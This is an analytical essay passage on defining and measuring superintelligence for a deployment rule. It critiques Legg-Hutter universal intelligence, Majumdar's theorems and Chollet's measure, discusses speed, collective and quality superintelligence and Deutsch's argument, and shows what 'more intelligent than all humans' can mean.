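Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of weighting, even among weightings that, like those from a reference machine, give every computable environment some positive weight. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is such a weighting under which the agent scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. AIXI gets the top score under the weighting it was built with, but scores at most $\varepsilon$ under some other weighting whose top score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

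The result about AIXI depends on choosing how much weight each environment gets. For any agent, we can construct an environment where the agent's first move leads to no reward ever again, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and the remaining 1% is divided among all environments as before, the agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. Swapping the rewards raises the agent's score to at least 0.99.

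Agents can still differ a great deal under any one weighting, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody has to pick the weighting, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". In 2007, Hutter and Legg had listed its freedom from subjective criteria as one of its strengths. Leike and Hutter also call the machines behind their most extreme examples unnatural, and they use a slightly larger set of environments than the original. But nobody has found a natural machine to use instead. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but this failed because the average he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into a standard one still leaves somebody to choose the standard machine.

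The rigged weightings matter less for a deployment rule than the guesser and the navigator, because no regulator would adopt a reference machine under which doing nothing scores as highly intelligent. But if an AI system is better than people at mathematics and worse at judging social situations, two machines that both look reasonable might lead to different rankings of the system against people. Its developer would have every reason to argue for the machine that scored its system higher.

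Requiring dominance would avoid the need to choose weights. The AI system would have to do at least as well as each person in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. An AI system could not beat Maria, for example, at a game that gives points only for making the choices Maria would make. So even a dominance requirement could be met only if someone excluded some environments.

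### Why no human has a score

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the scores, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, and some of those run so long that you can't tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter say that they offer a definition, not a practical test.

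They defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. If statisticians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. It is better to define the ideal and keep improving the tests. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a definition is worthless unless we can measure with it, but a deployment rule is different because officials have to act on the tests they have.

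An approximate test is possible. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting each result by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Any such test still depends on the choice of machine, because it has to use some programming language, and it can try only a finite number of environments.

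Nobody has calculated a human score. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in very simple environments but could not guess how they would do in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for handling what we see and hear. They also wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs. The closest result comes from José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, a related test that uses a computable measure of complexity. It contains puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People have taken it, and Legg and Hutter call their results intuitively reasonable. But test-takers only predict or fill in letters and never have to act on anything.

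The weights would cause trouble even if we could calculate the scores. Suppose the shortest program that simulates the running of a certain hospital is a million bits long. An AI system that ran the hospital disastrously would lose at most $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ from its score. It would lose vastly more by earning slightly less in a game that takes ten bits to describe. A system could therefore beat every human on the formula and still be worse than a competent manager at the job someone wants to give it. (In practice, an agent that learned well in nearly every simple environment would probably be useful in complicated ones too, but the score doesn't guarantee it.)

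### No free lunch

Some critics think that David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem rules out universal intelligence. The theorem implies that any two methods of solving problems do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. For example, suppose you see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings. Repeating the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and switching is right for the other four. Neither rule is better until you know something about which strings tend to turn up.

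So no method is best regardless of what the world is like, and anyone who learns from experience relies on assumptions about it. The theorem still allows some methods to be much better than others in our world, where some problems turn up more often than others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple. An AI system that outdid every human at every human job would not contradict the theorem, because it could be worse than us at problems that nobody ever meets.

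Legg and Hutter give much the same answer, that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights aren't equal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, nevertheless use the theorem to call Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". They add that an agent with finite energy could spend almost none on each of infinitely many tasks. But an agent can put more effort into the tasks that carry more weight, and a single method of learning can serve for many tasks. Their argument may show that no real system could get close to the top of the scale, but to be more intelligent than all humans, a system only has to be higher on the scale than we are.

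### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives up on a single scale for all agents and instead lists what a claim of general intelligence must specify to be meaningful: a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tools. Majumdar argues that without these, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

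Take the claim that a program is good at translation. Someone has to say whether this includes poetry, how often the text is in Welsh, whether a mistranslated dose counts the same as a clumsy phrase, and whether the program gets a second or an hour per page. Majumdar's definition of AGI has nine requirements, and the one for breadth is

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

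In words, agent $A$ with budget $B$ must have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of reaching the pass mark $\theta$ on a task $\tau$ drawn from the distribution $\mu$. (In Legg and Hutter's formula, $\mu$ stood for an environment.) If $\delta$ is 5%, the agent may fail up to one task in twenty on average.

The requirement to specify these things is reasonable, but the theorems support it less than Majumdar suggests. One theorem states that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one distribution containing only a task the system does well and another containing only a task it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two levels of performance. This shows little more than that a system can be good at one thing and bad at another.

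Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. The proof adds tasks that the agent fails, and their share must be larger than $\delta$. If an agent passes every task in the current mix and the rule tolerates 5% failures, replacing 1% of the tasks can't make it fail the rule. A tiny change would matter only to an agent already at the limit. A theorem about robustness has a similar gap. Majumdar concludes that a guarantee fails if some change to the tasks makes the agent worse on any share of them, however small. But if the guarantee tolerates trouble on 5% of tasks and the change causes trouble on 1%, the guarantee still holds, so the argument works only when the tolerance is zero.

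Another theorem is correct but leaves out the case that matters most for superintelligence. For a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible task distributions equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that any claim of AGI based on average performance must state a distribution. But an agent that does well even on its worst task does well under every distribution. Likewise, a system that beats every person at every task on a list also beats them on average under every distribution. We would need to know the list, the scoring and the resources, but not how often each task comes up.

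Finally, Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI, and that a system therefore can't certify itself. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can look at any other program's code and always determine a non-trivial fact about what it computes. The difficulty comes from programs that may never stop. Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so a tester could run one on a task until it finished or its budget ran out, and Rice's theorem probably doesn't apply. Even if it does, it rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible program. A regulator needs a reliable enough answer about one system, which testing on a few thousand tasks might provide.

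Majumdar's list is useful without the theorems. A contract that let a company deploy a system once it was "generally more capable than humans" would specify none of the four things on the list, and the people drafting the contract could use the list to see what is missing.

### Narrowing the question

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, suggest that anyone who finds all computable tasks too broad could restrict the sum to tasks of "current and future human interest", either leaving other tasks out completely or giving them less weight. This would answer the complaint about the hospital, because running hospitals would count and most ten-bit games would not. But somebody would have to list the tasks and decide whether composing a sonnet counts for as much as designing a drug. Including future interests also means predicting what people will want. Leaving tasks out completely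 would also invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

Choosing another reference machine is a less drastic way to do the same thing. A machine on which human tasks had short programs would give those tasks large weights. The dependence on the machine is then useful, but only because choosing the machine now means judging what matters to people.

Genewein and colleagues describe their use of the score as "not literal". They use it as a reason to think that machine intelligence lies on a continuum with a theoretical upper end, which doesn't require exact scores. This is sensible, much as an engineer can learn from the theory of a perfect engine that nobody can build. But the score doesn't establish where on the continuum superintelligence begins. To locate that point, they go back to comparing a system with groups of human experts, so they again have to decide which experts and which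 tasks.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet makes a more radical change by measuring how efficiently a system learns. He thinks skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It had learned only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

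Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from the ones it practised on. For a fair comparison with people, Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small collections have a number.

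This deals well with the worry that a system has merely memorised the answers, but it doesn't give us a universal scale. Chollet thinks an absolute scale is the wrong goal and that using humans as the frame of reference is "necessary". He also calls the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective". His formal version assumes a fixed universal Turing machine, so it also depends on a choice of reference machine. Testers must also decide what counts as experience. An AI system that has read most of the internet before the test has either had an enormous amount of practice or started with unusual priors, and either way it is hard to find a person to compare it with.

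Chollet says that his is one useful definition among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. The larger problem for a deployment rule is that a system can learn inefficiently and still become highly capable. Suppose an AI system needs a thousand times as much practice as a chemist but becomes a better chemist than anyone alive. On Chollet's measure, it could be less intelligent than the people it outperforms. A ban on systems more intelligent than all humans would then not apply to it, even if it could design a nerve agent that no human chemist could.

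## Faster, more numerous or better: ways of exceeding human thought

An AI system could be a better chemist than anyone alive in several ways. It might think much as a human chemist does but faster, do the work of thousands of chemists at once, or have ideas that no chemist would ever have had. Bostrom's 2014 book calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for saying little about what intelligence is and for using three different conceptions of it. Readers have to decide whether a faster mind or a larger team is more intelligent or only gets more done.

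### One mathematician, a thousand times faster

Suppose engineers copy the mind of Ruth, an ordinary university mathematician, onto a computer that runs it a thousand times faster than her brain. She would get through a year's work in under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. If a colleague answered her email the next day, the wait would feel to her like nearly three years.

In a three-hour exam, Ruth would have the equivalent of four months to think, so she would probably beat much better mathematicians. With no time limit, she would hand in the same answers as she would at normal speed. Whether she is more intelligent or only more productive therefore depends on whether the test has a time limit.

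Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether anyone inside a virtual world would notice if everything in it sped up evenly. If Ruth's colleagues, library and office clock all ran a thousand times faster too, a proof that used to take her three weeks would still take three weeks by that clock, and her work would seem no cleverer to her colleagues. Hutter therefore distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence.

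Speed is also a poor substitute for a good method. There are about 60 million billion round trips through 20 cities. Finding the shortest by checking one trip a second would take nearly two billion years, or nearly two million at Ruth's new speed. A method published in 1962 needs only about 400 million simple steps, which would take 13 years at one a second. Someone who thought of that method and worked at ordinary speed would finish long before Ruth if she checked every trip.

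But Ruth would also learn. After one year on the computer she would have a thousand years of experience, and if her memory and patience held up, she might well be a better mathematician than anyone alive. She would then be ahead even in an exam with no time limit.

### A million copies of her

Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, define this form as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Whether a million Ruths would qualify depends on how well their work divides. Suppose that a share $s$ of a project has to be done in order, because each step needs the result of the one before, and that the copies can split the rest perfectly. Then $n$ copies finish the project faster by a factor of

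$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work has to be done in order, a million Ruths need just over a tenth of the time one Ruth would take, while a single Ruth running a thousand times faster needs a thousandth of it. Human teams also benefit from their members knowing different things, but copies of Ruth would all start out with the same knowledge.

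The copies would do much better at problems where one good idea is enough. If each independently has one chance in 100,000 of finding a certain proof this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. They can check the proof, so they will know who succeeded. The team might then prove something that no living mathematician has been able to prove, even though no member is more gifted than Ruth. We could reasonably call the team more intelligent than she is, as we might call a committee wiser than its members. But a million copies won't find an idea that Ruth could never have had. And when nobody can check the answers to a question, such as whether to trust a business partner, the team can't tell which answer is best.

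One commenter in the reading group used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the extra scientists seemed to have added almost nothing. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, replied that researchers do the easy experiments first and that each of his own had been much harder than the last. He also doubted that science could keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. That seems right, so the estimate doesn't show that the extra scientists were useless, though it does suggest that a million minds may achieve far less than a million times as much as one.

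### A mind that grasps what nobody else can

*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This does little to explain what "more intelligent" means. Bostrom more usefully compares the gap between such a system and humans to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it.

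Such a mind might find a proof that Ruth would never find but could follow once she saw it. It might also understand something that she could never follow, however long anyone spent explaining it. We call a great mathematician more gifted than Ruth because he finds proofs that she misses, even if she can follow them all afterwards. So a mind that has better ideas than we do in the same amount of time is clearly more intelligent, even if we can understand them.

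Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For instance, a million Ruths might design a mind much better than Ruth's. Anyone who fears only quality superintelligence therefore has some reason to worry about the other two.

### Deutsch's argument that nothing exceeds us in kind

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any mind could understand what people never could. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he tells the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that AGIs will be capable of the same types of thinking as humans and no others. His argument has four premises:

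1. The brain is Turing-complete, meaning that it can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. Any difference in hardware between a brain and another thinker therefore comes down to speed and memory.
3. We can add speed and memory to our own thinking with whatever technology the other thinker uses.
4. With enough of both, no concept is closed to us, so we can reach any explanation that another thinker can.

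*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) gives two reasons to believe that minds are Turing-complete. Alan Turing based his imaginary machine on a person doing calculations, and many people have learned to use systems that can express any computation, some with fewer than two dozen rules. But brains lack the unlimited memory of a true Turing machine. A person with a pencil and endless paper comes closer, but could carry out every step of a program without knowing what it was for. So being able to run any program doesn't guarantee being able to understand whatever another mind understands.

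Deutsch gives a good argument for the claim that only speed and memory matter. Even if another mind had special hardware for love or mathematical insight, that hardware would itself be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do the same job. But a large enough difference in memory could make some ideas unreachable in practice. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares a person who can hold seven items in short-term memory with a machine that can hold a trillion. People might fail to understand that machine's explanations even if they could understand them given infinite time.

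Deutsch would say that we can add the missing memory. Hutter objects that the artificial part of an augmented brain would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was superfluous. If a computer did 99.99% of Ruth's thinking, it would be odd to say that humans had kept up with computers. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about their own definition of superintelligence. People could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, but that clearly isn't what anyone means by human performance.

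The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that anyone who claims such a limit has to explain why it exists, since people could otherwise claim limits on anything. That is fair, but his own view also needs support. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a version of it as a conjecture that nobody has stated precisely, let alone proved. If $C_M$ is the set of concepts that a machine can understand and $C_H$ the set that people can, the "alien concepts" are those members of $C_M \setminus C_H$ (the ones only the machine has) that no explanation could convey to us, and nobody knows whether any exist.

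Patel raises a more practical objection. In a survey of American adults, between 21% and 24% were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could in principle, because what holds nearly all of them back is software, by which he means what they have learned and want to learn. He compares them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel points out that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that genes matter a good deal. Deutsch replies that adults may treat such twins alike in some way that researchers haven't measured. That is possible, but he gives no evidence for it.

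Deutsch also guesses that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If so, his points about hardware apply to apes too, yet apes can't do algebra. The difference must then be in the software, and an AI system might have better software than ours. Deutsch thinks human software can already create any explanation, but this is the least supported part of his argument.

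Even if he is right, his conclusion is about which thoughts are possible. In his sense, Ruth is as intelligent as the greatest mathematician in history, since she could in principle have had all the same ideas. People who propose "more intelligent than all humans" as a condition use "intelligent" in its ordinary sense, in which some mathematicians are more intelligent than others.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

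Turing machines also came up in a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length. In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out their case in the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues that used the no-free-lunch theorem against Legg and Hutter.

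Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They argue that Carlsen looks good at chess only next to other people, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. Humans adapt very well to tasks of the kind that mattered in our evolution and badly to many others. We think our intelligence is general because we can't see our blind spots. Hassabis finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering can play chess as well as Carlsen's does, and that people invented chess at all.

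Hassabis uses "general" to mean able in theory to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models are both approximately general in this sense. LeCun and his co-authors would call an intelligence general only if it did well, or could learn to do well, across the whole range of possible tasks with the time, memory and attention it actually has.

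These claims are compatible, and each side accepts much of the other's. Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say their point would stand even if brains were. LeCun says we play chess badly because we search too slowly and remember too little, the same limits that Hassabis sets aside.

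Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that people can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions, which is true of every computer too. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer to each combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs. Most such rules can't be described in anything much shorter than a full list of the answers, and because that list has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, no AI system will ever learn one of these rules. The argument shows that humans aren't universal, but it gives no reason to think that AI would be any closer.

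The two men also largely agreed about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted that existing large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. They disagree about whether abilities in theory should count as intelligence, and about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and write that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. Researchers can test that prediction by comparing general and specialised systems on the same job.

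One proposed alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that we can't do. It would be measured by how fast it acquires new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of tasks, but the proposal leaves open what makes a task useful. The definition would be awkward as a condition for deployment, because a system could meet it before learning anything. Such a system might be worse than a student at chemistry on Monday and better than every chemist by Friday, so a regulator would have to decide whether to judge it by its abilities before or after learning.

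### More output from the same mind

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. If Ruth's mind moved to a computer, these advantages might help her as follows.

| Advantage | What it would do for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | She could take in several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | She could think more in the same time |
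| Working memory and memorisation | She could hold a very long proof in mind and remember most of the literature |
| Substrate independence | She could move to a faster or cheaper computer |
| Lossless replication | She could make copies that know everything she knows |
| Shared experience | Her copies could pass on what they learn almost at once |

Most of these would give us more of Ruth's thinking without making it any better. So would falling costs, which could continue even if the best AI systems never improved again. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls each year to a quarter of its previous level. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

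Memory is harder to classify. A person can notice that a trick from one field solves a problem in another only if they have both in mind, so a Ruth who remembered all of mathematics would notice many more such links. She would then have better ideas, which is what we mean by quality. More capacity could also hinder abstraction. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world because we can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems seem to pick up some of our abstractions from human data, but they don't know whether that is enough.

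Recent AI mathematics shows how output and quality can come apart. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, which is impressive mainly as output. They also mention a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. That is much better evidence of quality. Yet Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a talk at MIT in December, has Hassabis saying that AI systems still make mistakes on basic questions and lack the originality to pose something like the Riemann hypothesis. (Very few mathematicians could do that either, so he is comparing AI with the best of us.)

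To find out how much of an AI system's lead comes from better thinking, researchers could give people the same number of attempts and as much time to think. If the lead disappears, it came from speed or numbers. The comparison would be rough, since people get tired and nobody knows how many hours of human thought equal an hour of an AI system's. For some purposes, the source of the lead wouldn't matter. A million ordinary chemists working together might design a nerve agent as surely as one brilliant chemist could. But a hospital that replaced its radiologists with a million copies of one doctor would need to know how good that doctor was, because all the copies would misread the same kinds of scans she did.

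## Which humans: anyone, the best in each field, or everyone together

The "all humans" part of the condition is harder to specify than it looks. Majumdar objects that "human" is a poor standard of comparison because people differ in culture, upbringing, education and tools. That is a serious problem for "as intelligent as a human", which requires a typical human to compare with. "More intelligent than all humans" requires a comparison only with the people at the top, but different people are at the top in different fields, and most of them would do better still with colleagues, equipment and a few more years.

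### How rarely one person is best at two things

Suppose that verbal reasoning and spatial reasoning both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which most people are near the average and extreme scores are rare. Among 8 billion people, the top scorer in verbal reasoning, whom we can call Ana, would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, because that is the level only one person in 8 billion exceeds. (Her expected score is slightly higher, about 6.4. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares ways of working it out.)

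If the correlation between the two abilities is $r$, someone who is $z$ standard deviations above the mean in one will, on average, be $rz$ standard deviations above the mean in the other. Two mental tests usually have a correlation of about 0.5, so Ana's expected score in spatial reasoning is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That is better than 99.9% of people, but roughly six million would still do better. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

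| Correlation | Ana's expected score in spatial reasoning | People who do better than that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 230 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 6 million |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 50 |

Ana might beat her expected score, but with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that she also comes first in spatial reasoning is well under one in a thousand.

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains the pattern by comparing how many people there are at each level of ability. In Lewis's example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and hard work, which are unrelated to each other. For every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, about 500 are 3 standard deviations above it. The 10 will be richer on average, but a few of the 500 will also be exceptionally hard-working, and they will probably be richer than any of the 10. Similarly, Lewis notes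 that the tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but aren't the best.

The best all-rounder is also a long way from the top in each field. Take ten abilities, each with a correlation of 0.5 with every other. People's averages over the ten have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.74,$$

so the highest average among 8 billion people is about 6.3 × 0.74, or 4.7. Someone who scored 4.7 in all ten would be the most able person alive by this measure, and yet about 11,000 people would beat her in each ability.

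These figures are illustrations and could be badly wrong. A sample of a few thousand test-takers seldom includes anyone more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, so it can't show whether the bell curve or the correlation still holds at 6.3 standard deviations. Some kinds of success clearly have fatter tails than a bell curve. Lewis notes that the richest people are much further above average in wealth than in intelligence. If an ability had a fat enough tail, its top scorer could be so far ahead of everyone else that she led in related fields too.

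The correlation may also be lower among very able people, an idea psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. As *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* explains it, the general factor $g$ contributes less to the separate abilities of people who have a lot of it, so each person's abilities are more uneven. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, pooled 408 studies from a century of research and found support for the law.

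Other evidence is less clear. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins who took four tests at ages 7, 9 and 10. The tests had less in common among the abler children at every age, but the difference was mostly small enough to be due to chance. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, used a simulation to show that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could produce the same pattern. Children who are ill on the day may do badly on every test, which would raise the correlations among low scorers even if the law were false. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, found that one statistical effect shifts two of the usual signs of the law in opposite directions,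 so clear support for it may be rare. The law is plausible but unsettled. If it holds, people like Ana are even more uneven than a correlation of 0.5 implies.

Training separates people further, because expertise takes years, while most mental tests need little preparation. Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes grading AI by how long people need for the same tasks. One reader of it points out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. If a field takes ten years to master, someone with a forty-year career can master four. The world's best surgeon might have had the talent to be a great physicist, but she spent those years on surgery. So even if talent for one field always came with talent for every other, the best surgeon, physicist and chess player would probably be three different people.

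### Four readings of "all humans"

Because people's strengths differ so much, a system can be ahead of "all humans" in at least four senses.

| Reading | What the system has to beat |
|---|---|
| Each person overall | The best overall score that any one person has |
| Per-task human best | On each task, whoever is best at that task |
| A coordinated group | On each task, what a stated number of people can do together in a stated time |
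| Humanity as a whole | Everything that 8 billion people can do between them |

Suppose that a system scores exactly 5 in each of the ten abilities. Its average is 5 and the best human average is 4.7, so it is ahead of each person overall. But about 2,300 people beat it in any given ability, so it is well short of the per-task human best. The gap between these two readings is a matter of arithmetic. If $q_i(h)$ is person $h$'s score on task $i$, and there are $n$ tasks, then

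$$\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_h q_i(h).$$

The left side is the highest average any one person achieves, which is 4.7 in the example. The right side is the average of the top scores, which is 6.3. Reaching it usually takes ten different people.

Ngo had this distinction in mind when he predicted in 2023 that AI would "beat any human" at writing effective plans by the end of 2025. He explained that he meant AI would write better plans than any one person could, averaged over all the businesses that hire the consultancy McKinsey, not that it would beat the best human in each domain. Someone who had spent a career in airlines might still write a better plan for an airline. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, but they reserve the word for something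 stronger.

If the system improved until it scored 7 in everything, it would beat the best individual in each ability but could still lose to a group of people. About a hundred mathematicians took several decades to classify the finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks of symmetry, and their proof fills more than ten thousand pages. A system that was a little better than any living mathematician, but no faster, would probably not have finished that proof alone in a human lifetime.

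A larger group isn't always harder to beat, though. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues therefore define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Under that definition, a system that beats the group must also beat everyone in it.

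The right human comparison also depends on whether the system is one copy or many. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Comparing a million copies with one mathematician would be rather like comparing a university with one, so a group of people is the fairer comparison for such a system.

A system can outdo any group on any one problem and still fall short of humanity as a whole. Suppose it can beat any 50,000 experts, but only by using all the world's AI computers. It can outdo either the cancer researchers or the chip designers this year, but humanity can work on both problems at once while also doing its other work, such as growing food. Ngo suggests that the principled way to account for this is to consider what fraction of the world's computing power a system needs. He expects that fraction to be negligible for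 nearly every task that AI can do at all. If he is right, a system that could beat any group on any problem would not be far from beating humanity as a whole.

People slip between these readings without noticing. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that "humans are general" can mean either that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things or that human intelligence can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. A plumber is usually not good at advanced mathematics, so an AI that has to match human generality in the second sense has to match a great many people at once.

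In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre defines "full AGI" as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top human experts. He acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence, and says that large collections of top experts would have it if combined. To picture it, he suggests combining the ten most capable people you know of into one person, who also speaks 100 languages and never gets tired. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

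Aguirre's full AGI is therefore close to what Morris and colleagues call artificial superintelligence. Two regulators who agreed on every fact about a system could still disagree about whether it was a superintelligence if one used Aguirre's definition and the other used Morris's. This makes little difference to Aguirre's own proposal, because he wants to stop both full AGI and superintelligence. But a law that banned only superintelligence as he defines it would still allow full AGI, including systems that Morris and colleagues might call superintelligence.

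### The human in "human-level"

Definitions of AGI can also set a very high bar by accident. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025) argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like a requirement for ordinary ability but requires genius in every field, because it includes things that only geniuses can do. Almost everyone who uses the phrase would agree that their neighbours have general intelligence, even though their neighbours don't meet this definition.

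Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) avoid this in their Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by comparing AI with individual people. They conclude that the large language models of early 2026 already had general intelligence, to the extent that individual people have it. According to Johnson's description of their argument for the University of California, they do not require a system to be free of errors, master every field or think like a human. They also don't require it to learn quickly. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took one year.

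Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In their view, the best models had reached the expert tier but not the superhuman one.

Most people would fail the expert tier, so Chen and colleagues can fairly say that AI has done more than we normally ask of a person before calling them intelligent. But their label for the top tier is misleading. Einstein made revolutionary breakthroughs, and he was human. "Superhuman" here means beyond nearly everyone, and a system could reach that tier in physics while remaining behind the best physicists. (AI has moved on since their commentary appeared. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof, in a form that a computer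 can check, of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers.)

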